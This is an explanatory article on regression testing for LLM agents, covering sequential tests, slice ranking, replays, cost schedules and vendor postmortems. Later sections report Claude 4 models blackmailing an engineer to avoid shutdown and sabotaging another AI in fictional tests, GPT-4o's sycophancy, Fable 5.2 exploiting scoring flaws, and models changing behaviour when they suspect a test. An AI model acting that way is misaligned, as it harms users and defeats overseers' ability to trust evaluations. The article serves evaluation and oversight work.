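*AgentAssay* reports a larger saving. The project ran 7,605 trials with five models in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and programming. In the cost comparison, the SPRT stopped after 22 trials instead of 100, a reduction of 78%. However, the agents in that experiment passed every trial, so the test always stopped at the same point, and 78% is the saving for an agent that never fails. The experiment also can't show how often the test catches a drop in the pass rate, because there was no drop.

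This kind of early stopping makes an ordinary significance test unreliable. If an engineer checks the p-value after every batch and stops when it falls below 5%, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks, the false-alarm rate of a two-sided 5% test rises to about 14%. The SPRT's limits already account for a check after every trial.

Sometimes the testing budget runs out before it is clear whether a version meets the required pass rate, so *AgentAssay* allows a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as "pass" and "fail". It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the version's true pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the requirement, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose the requirement is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its trials. After 50 trials, the interval runs from about 79%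 to 96%, so the verdict is "inconclusive". After 200 trials, the lower end is just above 85%, so the verdict is "pass".

A comparison of two versions fails only if the drop in performance is both statistically significant and larger than a minimum the team has chosen. It passes only if there were enough trials to make detecting a drop of that size likely. A release gate can then let a pass through, block a failure and send an inconclusive result to a person.

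The SPRT as described here compares the candidate with a fixed standard, so the team has to know the baseline's pass rate fairly well. A team that applies early stopping to a whole suite has to run the cases in random order. Otherwise the test could stop after a hundred ordinary refund cases, before it reached the first gift card case.

*AgentAssay* also proposes starting the score from an earlier version's results instead of from zero. The error rates then hold only if the new version's pass rate is close to the old one's, which is what the team is testing.

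### What a changed fingerprint means

A verdict of pass or fail uses very little of what a run contains. *AgentAssay* also reduces each run's log to a behavioural fingerprint of 14 numbers. They cover how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and what the run cost. Hotelling's *T*² test, an extension of the t-test to several measurements at once, compares the two versions' average fingerprints:

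*T*² = [*n*_A *n*_B / (*n*_A + *n*_B)] (**f**_A − **f**_B)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (**f**_A − **f**_B)

Here **f**_A and **f**_B are the average fingerprints of *n*_A baseline runs and *n*_B candidate runs, and *S* describes how much fingerprints vary among runs of the same version. The formula measures shifts relative to this variation, so a small shift in a normally steady number can count for more than a large shift in an erratic one.

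With about 20 trials, the fingerprint test had a reported 86% power to detect changes in behaviour, whether or not those changes mattered. The pass-or-fail tests had no detection power, but the pass rate stayed at 100%, so there was no regression for them to find. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation.

If the shop's assistant starts looking up each order twice before a refund, its fingerprint changes, whether the second lookup prevents mistakes or only wastes money. An assistant that refunds $83 instead of $38 can use the same tools, take the same steps and write a reply of the same length, so its fingerprint hardly changes. Fingerprints are most useful for changes that pass rates aren't designed to detect, such as the Qwen Code release that fixed the same share of bugs with 52% more tokens. For other changes, a different fingerprint is a reason to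 read some transcripts.

### Testing the likeliest failures first

A team that can afford to run only part of its suite can start with the cases that a change most likely broke. *CASPER* tries to find these cases for a coding agent, using the 500 cases in SWE-bench Verified.

The team first runs every case on the baseline and keeps the logs. Software calculates ten signals from each log, such as the share of turns the agent spent testing its work, how many of those tests failed, and how closely the agent followed the steps in its instructions. An evolutionary search then sorts the cases into slices. It starts from random groupings, moves and swaps cases between slices, and favours groupings whose slices contain cases with similar signals and the same result. The search produced 52 or 60 slices of 5 to 19 cases. On average, at least 97% of the cases in a slice had the same result, compared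 with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods. The slices group cases by the agent's behaviour rather than by topic, so a developer may find them hard to name.

When a new version arrives, the team runs one to four cases from every slice. A classifier trained on earlier changes uses the difference in failures to label each slice as regressed, improved or unchanged. Regressed slices come first, and slices with the same label are ordered by how far the new logs have shifted the agent's predicted chance of failure.

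The researchers tested the ranking on two model changes and two prompt edits. For each, they measured how quickly someone working down the list would find the regressed slices. The score is the area under a curve that plots the share of regressed slices found against the share of the list inspected:

| Change | Random order | Ranking from 1 case per slice | Ranking from 4 cases per slice |
|---|---|---|---|
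| Devstral Small 2 → Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.447 | 0.481 | 0.610 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Opus 4.5 | 0.409 | 0.468 | 0.598 |
| First prompt edit | 0.403 | 0.540 | 0.577 |
| Second prompt edit | 0.426 | 0.543 | 0.613 |

Across all settings, the ranking scored 8% to 49% higher than random order. Even a perfect ranking would score well below 1, because half the slices in each test list had regressed and finding them all requires going through at least half the list.

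Ranking the slices, though, first requires running four cases from each, which takes 208 or 240 runs, more than 40% of the suite. Random order needs no runs, so it is a weak baseline. A fairer baseline would sort the slices by the failures in those same runs, which would show whether the log signals add anything. The published scores also come from the best of 12 variants of the method.

Some of the regressions may also be due to chance. A slice counted as regressed if its failure rate rose at all, and the search chose slices for their uniform results on a single baseline run, so a second run of the same version would probably have made some of the all-pass slices look worse. A team using *CASPER* would have to design its own signals and collect full results for several past changes to train the classifier.

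### Dropping cases that never flip

Kübler and colleagues derive another saving from the fact that only flips count in the paired test. In the shop's first comparison, 40 of the 400 cases flipped. If the team had known in advance which 360 would not flip, it could have skipped them and got the same p-value at a tenth of the cost.

Removing the cases that never flip also leaves the test's power unchanged, so running them adds only cost. With *N* cases, a flip rate *p* and a true loss δ, the chance of detecting the loss depends on √(*N*/*p*) × δ. Keeping only the cases that flip reduces their number to *Np*, but it raises the measured loss to δ/*p* and the flip rate to 1. The value becomes √(*Np*) × δ/*p*, which equals the original.

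Nobody knows in advance which cases will flip between right and wrong after a change, so Kübler and colleagues looked for cases that probably wouldn't. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times, with a little randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. The model got 5,604 questions right every time or wrong every time, and removing these cut the set by almost half. When the researchers compared two compressed versions of the model with the original, the removed questions contained 14% of the flips for the version with 4-bit weights and 11% for the version with 8-bit attention.

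If the flips lost by trimming split between gains and losses as the others did, losing 14% of them lowers √(*N*/*p*) × δ by about 7%, while dropping as many questions at random would lower it by about a quarter. But the ten preliminary runs took about 120,000 answers, and trimming saves about 5,600 in each later test of a model, so it reduces the total number of answers only after more than 20 tests. A team that already runs its suite every night has the repeated results and doesn't need the preliminary runs.

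Trimming cases that always pass or always fail suits changes that act like a little added noise, such as compressing the model or moving it to another host. It would be a serious mistake for most edits to an application. A good regression suite consists mostly of cases that always pass, so trimming would discard nearly all of it, and the team would not notice a harness fault that stopped every refund. Cases that always fail are safer to drop because they can't get worse, but the team then won't see whether a change has fixed them.

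Scores on a trimmed set also exaggerate the loss. On the 40 cases that flipped, the shop's 3-point drop would look like 30 points.

### Replaying recorded runs

Some tests can run without calling the model. Chronicle, software by Chawla and Koul, records the input and output each time an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. A developer can later replay the run, using the recorded outputs for any steps that don't need to run again.

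One of the six failures in their benchmark is a refund for an amount taken from the order number. In the shop, this would be a request to refund $4,417 for the kettle in order 4417. Suppose the developers respond by adding a limit to the refund tool. To check the repair, they use a cut-point replay:

1. The replay returns the model's recorded request to refund $4,417.
2. The new version of the refund tool runs on that request.
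3. The model runs live on the tool's response.
4. The test checks that the tool blocked the refund.

Restarting the whole conversation might not reproduce the failure, since the model could request the right amount this time. Replaying every step wouldn't help either, because the new code would never run. In the benchmark, tests that replayed every step failed both the faulty tools and the repaired ones in all six incidents.

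To see what else the cut-point tests could catch, Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as altering a comparison or a number. The tests caught 51. Another 110 made no difference on the recorded inputs, and the other 31 changed only details that the tests deliberately ignore, such as a status label. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through. A replay therefore protects well against the same incident but less well against similar ones. For example, a test with a $4,417 refund won't reveal that somebody has raised the limit from $100 to $1,000, because the refund exceeds both limits.

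With the benchmark's simulated model, all six tests ran in 3.6 milliseconds. With a real model, step 3 would require a model call and reintroduce some randomness. A team that only wants to check the tool can replay that step too. If new code runs a recorded step more or fewer times than before, the replay stops with an error, and the team has to record a new run.

Developers can also write the model's responses by hand, and software engineers call these stand-ins mocks. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from BMW and Amazon Web Services does this. The tests are structural, meaning that they check which tools the agent called and with what inputs, instead of judging its wording. In one test of an assistant for drivers, mocked responses cover a greeting and a check of the car. The real model then takes over, and the test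 passes if the agent looks up the free appointments and books one to fit winter tires. The same check works when the driver writes in German or Chinese, because the right tool call doesn't depend on the language. Kohl and colleagues report faster diagnosis and lower costs from their own projects, but they did not measure either.

A replayed or mocked response cannot reveal a change in the model, because the model doesn't generate it during the test. If the provider updates the model overnight, the test still passes on the old answer. When GPT-4 began to wrap its code in backquotes in 2023, a replay would have kept feeding the harness the old code without them. Replays also miss the effects of edits to the prompt or the search index, since the recorded answer was a response to the old text. Replays and mocks are therefore useful for testing the code around the model, but only live trials can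 test the model itself and its response to a new prompt or new passages.

Recorded runs can also be used to check whether the version in use follows a new rule. If the shop decides that the assistant must verify a customer's identity before every refund, a few lines of code can search last month's logs for violations at no model cost. *AgentAssay*'s headline saving of 100% comes from analysing stored runs in this way. But a new version has no stored runs, so storage can supply only the baseline for a regression test. The paper acknowledges that the new version must be run live.

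### Matching the check to the change

*AgentAssay* recommends cheaper, sequential testing for everyday edits and a fixed, larger number of trials for releases. Kohl and colleagues add a rule about order: test single components first, then how they work together, then the whole application, and stop at the first level that fails. For the shop, at 4 cents a conversation, a schedule could look like this:

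| When | What the team runs | Live trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every edit | Ordinary software tests, mocked tests, replays of past incidents | Few or none | Under $1 |
| Edit to the prompt, settings, tool descriptions or retrieval | Also the 12 must-pass cases five times each, and 100 other cases once, drawn from every slice | 160 | $6.40 |
| Every night | All 400 cases once, on the version in use | 400 | $16 |
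| Release, or a change of model or host | All 400 cases, five times on each version | 4,000 | $160 |

The nightly run also provides the baseline results for the next day's prompt edits, so checking an edit requires new trials of only the edited prompt. The baseline results can be up to a day old, so if an edit looks harmful, the team can rerun the baseline on the affected cases before blaming the edit.

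In a month with 200 code edits, 40 prompt edits and 4 releases, the live trials in the last three rows would cost about $1,400. Running the release check on all 244 changes would cost about $39,000. At these prices, the shop has little need for early stopping or a ranking of slices. A team whose agent costs $10 a run would pay $40,000 for one release check of this size, so it has much more to gain from both.

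With 100 cases, the everyday check can reliably detect a drop of about 8 points if 10% of results flip. An edit that lowers the score by 3 points will usually go undetected until the next release, when perhaps ten prompt edits could be responsible. The team can find the right one by testing the version from the middle of the list to see which half contains the loss, then dividing that half in the same way. Ten edits take at most four such steps, and only the affected cases have to run. If the loss is in the 40 gift-card cases, four steps with five trials per case take 800 trials and cost $32.

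## Why do regressions reach users after the evals have passed?

OpenAI and Anthropic can afford far more testing than the shop, but both have shipped regressions that their evals missed. Between them, they have published accounts of three such incidents. The accounts are self-reported and cover only faults that somebody eventually noticed, but they are unusually specific about which checks ran and how people interpreted the results.

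### GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company built and tested the update.

OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Feedback from these buttons can favour replies that agree with the user.

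Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering reply scores 0.6, while on signals that reward agreement they score 0.4 and 0.9. If each of two changes moves 20% of the total weight from the main signal to the agreement signals, either change would look harmless when tested alone, because the honest reply would still win by 0.72 to 0.66. With both changes, the flattering reply would win by 0.72 to 0.64.

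OpenAI also tested the combined model, so separate testing can't be the whole explanation. Results on the offline evals, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The safety evals that could block a release mostly tested for harm by malicious users. No eval in the release process tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers at the company were studying related problems.

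OpenAI also checked the finished model in two other ways. It ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among other measures, and OpenAI had trained the updated model partly to score well on those clicks. A good result was therefore weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way. OpenAI also had expert testers use the model, and some of them felt that it was slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update after weighing the favourable numbers against the testers' vague unease.

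By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy evals to the release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence is an indirect measurement or a tester's judgement.

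### Claude, August and September 2025

An application can also get worse when its developers have changed nothing and the provider has not retrained the model. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the serving software that degraded some of its answers:

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change to the way Anthropic spread its traffic made the fault more common from August 29, and in the worst hour it affected 16%.
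- A misconfiguration on the Google chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A Thai or Chinese word could turn up in an English reply, or an obvious syntax error in a program.
- The server picks out the most probable next tokens before it chooses one, and on the Google chips it used a fast approximate method to do so. A compiler fault sometimes made this method return the wrong tokens. An old workaround had been hiding the fault, and engineers exposed it when they removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

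Anthropic's evals did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose a stray token spoils one step of a coding case in 20% of trials, and the model repairs the damage nine times out of ten. The pass rate falls by only 2 points, although a fifth of users see something go wrong. Checking only the final state is usually the better way to grade, but it misses the errors that the model repairs.

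The routing fault also affected users unevenly. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, points out that the routing was "sticky", so a session that had landed on the wrong server tended to stay there. One developer could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing unusual. A test run that started on the right server would also have shown nothing unusual.

Anthropic relied heavily on users' reports to find the faults. Its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. On September 9, more than a month after the first fault began, the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), announced that two faults had been fixed. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped isolate them, and said it was still investigating complaints about another model, Opus 4.1. It denied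 that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It also promised evals that separate working servers from broken ones more reliably, and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use. The shop can also test the servers its customers use by sending its nightly cases through the same route as customers' messages and opening a new session for each case. Even so, a fault in 0.8% of sessions would affect only about 3 of its 400 cases, and the model would recover in some of those. The shop would have had little chance of noticing anything before the end of August.

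### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become less intelligent and more forgetful. The model had not changed, and Anthropic traced the complaints to a setting, a bug in the harness and a line in the system prompt.

The setting was the default reasoning effort, which Anthropic lowered from high to medium on March 4. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the evals, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay on most tasks. Anthropic considered this a good trade and explained the change in a message inside the product. Users could raise the effort again, and Anthropic added notices and a selector to make that clearer, but most stayed on the default, and complaints continued. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. More test cases would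 not have prevented this regression, because the team had seen the drop in intelligence and misjudged how much users would mind.

A change to Claude Code on March 26 introduced the bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break, the new code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but it did so again on every later turn. This left the model with only its most recent block of reasoning, and if the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the code cleared that block too. The model repeated itself and chose odd tools. The requests also stopped matching the text that the provider had stored for cheap reuse, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

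This code had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One was running only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10. When it later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, along with the other code needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

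The line in the system prompt was the length limit that lowered the score on one eval by 3%, a drop Anthropic found only through ablation with a broader suite. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more, and it was in force from April 16 to April 20. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases the 3% figure is based on, but the drop was the same for both models it tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

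The changes reached different users at different times, so the symptoms depended on when people used the product and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Between March 26 and April 7, a user could be affected by the lower effort, the lost reasoning, both or neither. Anthropic began to investigate in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

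Anthropic's remedies address each way in which the checks failed:

- More of its staff will use exactly the version that the public gets.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad suite of evals for each model, with further tests of what each line does.
- A prompt change intended for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might trade away intelligence will have a waiting period, a broader suite and a gradual release.
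- An improved version of the automated code reviewer will see code from more of the company's repositories.

### Which checks could have caught them?

The three incidents include five causes of missed regressions, and each calls for a different change to the shop's testing.

| Cause | Example | What the shop could add |
|---|---|---|
| No case covers the behaviour | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | A customer who argues for a refund that the policy forbids |
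| The test differs from production | Staff using a different build of Claude Code | Nightly cases through the public website |
| Changes interact | GPT-4o's combined training changes | A full run on the exact combination that will ship |
| The fault needs a rare state | Reasoning lost after an idle hour | A conversation that resumes after a long break |
| People see the result and misjudge it | Lower reasoning effort; testers' doubts about GPT-4o | Limits agreed before the run, and a named person who can stop a release |

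Rare states are hard to cover partly because good testing practice starts each trial from a fresh copy of everything, so no trial contains a session that has been open for hours. The team has to build that state, with an existing conversation and a clock it can move forward. The test must also run long enough for the fault to appear. In Claude Code, clearing the reasoning on the first turn after the break was intended, so a test that stopped after one reply would have passed.

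A team can't test every combination of states. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the customer is signed in or has an earlier refund pending, make 1,024 combinations. But most of the benefit may come from testing the conditions in pairs, and six well-chosen cases can cover every combination of settings for every pair. A fault that needs three conditions together can still go undetected. The Claude Code bug was nearly such a fault, because it required an idle session and a further turn, and another experiment could prevent it.

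Interactions between changes are easier to deal with, because customers only ever get one combination. If four developers each test a prompt edit against the current version and then merge all four, nobody has tested the prompt that will ship. The release check has to run after the last merge and include cases that test the affected behaviour. OpenAI tested its final combination, but the test did not measure sycophancy, so it could not detect the interaction.

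### What real use can reveal

Evals test only the situations that someone thought to include. Others come up in real use, and teams have several ways to learn from them before a regression reaches every user.

A staged rollout gives the new version to a small share of users first. This exposes it to real requests and limits the harm from a fault, but the harm is limited only if each stage lasts long enough for the fault to become visible. OpenAI finished rolling out its GPT-4o update to all users in two days and recognized the problem two days later.

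A team may have to wait months to detect a small regression in live traffic. Suppose 10% of the shop's conversations normally end badly, and a new version adds a fault that ruins another 0.8%. If a tenth of the shop's 50,000 monthly conversations go to the new version, the team needs about 10,000 conversations on it, or two months of traffic, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a one-sided 5% test. Monitoring, which means automatic checks on live traffic, can be much faster when a fault causes something that almost never happens otherwise. If 0.8% of replies contain words in an alphabet the customer didn't use, a few hundred replies will probably include one. The shop could watch for that sign, for refunds larger than the order and for sudden changes in tokens per conversation.

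Cost figures can even reveal a quality problem. When Claude Code discarded its reasoning, its requests no longer matched the stored text, so a graph of the share of text reused in resumed sessions would probably have shown a sharp drop on March 26, though it would not have shown the cause. Monitoring also requires access to what users are experiencing, which Anthropic's privacy controls restricted in 2025, and it covers only what the team has decided to measure.

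An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, which separates the effect of the change from that of a holiday or a rise in traffic. It suits questions that users can answer well, such as whether a reply was clear. It works less well when users like something that is bad for them or the company. For example, the shop's customers would like an assistant that granted every refund, and it would do well in a test that counted only thumbs-up clicks, so the team would also have to measure wrongly granted refunds and repeat complaints.

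User reports can describe states that no tester imagined, and they led Anthropic to its faults in both years. For Claude Code, Anthropic credits people who used the feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. A reproducible example can become an eval case the same day. Most complaints are vaguer, and a product with many users receives some every day whether or not it has changed. The shop could automatically attach the release number, settings and session age to each complaint. If complaints about forgetfulness all came from resumed conversations, that pattern would point to the cause much sooner than the total number of complaints would.

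Users can also describe a problem better if they know what has changed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Critics said Anthropic had not been open about the Claude Code faults, but Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented them in full. That documentation came after weeks of complaints.

Experts who use a new version for an hour can notice something the team has no eval for. Their impressions are hard to weigh, since people who know that a model is new may also imagine differences. OpenAI's team could have quickly tested its testers' doubts by writing 50 messages in which someone proposes a rash plan, running both versions on them and counting how often each encouraged the plan. The results could have supported or stopped the launch. At Anthropic, staff used Claude Code daily, but many of them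 had a different version from the public, so their experience was a poorer guide to what users were getting than it seemed.

These methods find different faults, so there is reason to use several. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed evals for known risks with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers look for bad behaviour.

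### Tuning to the suite

A suite can also lose its value when developers use it for too long. Each time a case fails, someone edits the prompt until the case passes. After a year of this, the application may handle the cases in the suite very well but handle similar requests not much better than before.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme form of this problem in training models at Anthropic. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged another AI's work. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the tests from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and with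 nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

Training on test-like scenarios almost eliminated misbehaviour on the tests but did not reduce it on separate automated audits, which the training had not imitated. The training left the models much as they were and made the tests less useful for finding misaligned ones.

Training worked better on data in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model never faces the dilemma itself. Only 3 million tokens of this data produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also did best overall, among those compared, on an older version of the audit. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one particular trick for getting round a model's safeguards, but it becomes a problem when the test is meant to represent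 a much broader range of behaviour than it covers.

The shop doesn't train its model, but it can make the same mistake with its prompt. Suppose the assistant fails to mention part of a refund split between a card and a gift card. A developer adds the line "If the customer paid by card and gift card, state both amounts." The case now passes, but a customer who paid with two gift cards may still get an incomplete answer. The line "State the amount returned to every payment method" would cover both cases.

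To tell the two repairs apart, the team needs cases that the developers haven't seen. Whenever it writes a case from an incident, it can write several variations, with other products, payment methods and wording, and hide half of them from the developers. If an edit raises the pass rate by 30 points on the visible variations and by 5 points on the hidden ones, most of the gain is specific to the visible cases. The hidden set also becomes less reliable with use, because every decision based on its results gives developers some information about it, so the team has to replace some of the hidden cases regularly, preferably with recent requests from customers.

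### When a model suspects a test

These comparisons all assume that the application behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers. Recent models often recognize tests, and some behave differently when they do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's audits. Investigators look at the model's internal activity as well as its words, and a judge model decides whether a suspicion of being tested affected a real choice. This happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic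 published little about whether the suspicion made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

For a regression eval, the main difficulty is that these rates differ between versions. Let *r* be the share of real conversations in which a version behaves well, *s* the share when it suspects a test, and *q* the share of trials in which it has that suspicion. If it behaves normally in the other trials, its expected score is

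*r* + *q*(*s* − *r*)

The second term is the distortion caused by the test. It cancels out of a comparison only if it is the same for both versions. Suppose the shop's baseline verifies the customer's identity in 90% of real conversations. It suspects a test in 30% of trials and verifies identity in 98% of those, so it scores 92.4% on the eval. The candidate verifies identity in only 80% of real conversations, but it suspects a test in 90% of trials and also reaches 98% in those, so it scores 96.2%. The eval shows an improvement of about 4 points even though the candidate is 10 points worse with real customers.

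A small experiment suggests that real models can differ this much. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Fable model a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Runs with the shortcut, no added sentence | Runs with the shortcut, sentence added |
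|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer version looks 23 points better without the sentence and 46 points better with it, so the size of the improvement depends on how obvious the test is. The result comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 did exploit scoring flaws on a different task, where they were less obviously a trap. A team that tested only with obvious traps would have judged the model too favourably.

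A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evals and in similar real situations at OpenAI. In each long task, the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six did worse in the evals than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the eval was testing.

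Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose of the test moved their success rate substantially in one direction, and telling them a wrong purpose moved it in the other. These findings may well be compatible with the Fable 5.2 result, though they seem to conflict with it. The sentence that peralice added also revealed part of the purpose by mentioning that the benchmark measured behaviour, and the models and tasks were different.

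This is probably a smaller risk for the shop than for a company that tests for sabotage. An ordinary kettle refund doesn't look like a test of character, and identifying it as a likely test wouldn't make the model any better at calculating the $38. The risk is greater for cases about honesty, permission and identity, which are often the ones that must always pass.

The team can make its cases harder to recognize as tests by basing them on real conversations, with personal details replaced, and by avoiding names like Test User and order numbers like 12345. It can also repeat peralice's experiment by running the sensitive cases on both versions, with and without a sentence that reveals the test. If the sentence changes one version's results much more than the other's, the team shouldn't trust the difference between the two versions' scores. Searching the transcripts for remarks about being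 tested helps less, because a model can treat a case as a test without writing that down, and a company that rents its model can't inspect the model's internal activity.

A more direct check is to grade a sample of each version's real conversations with the same grader and compare the results with that version's eval scores. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two. The shop can't check the candidate this way until some customers are using it, so it would do so during a staged rollout, while most customers still have the old version.
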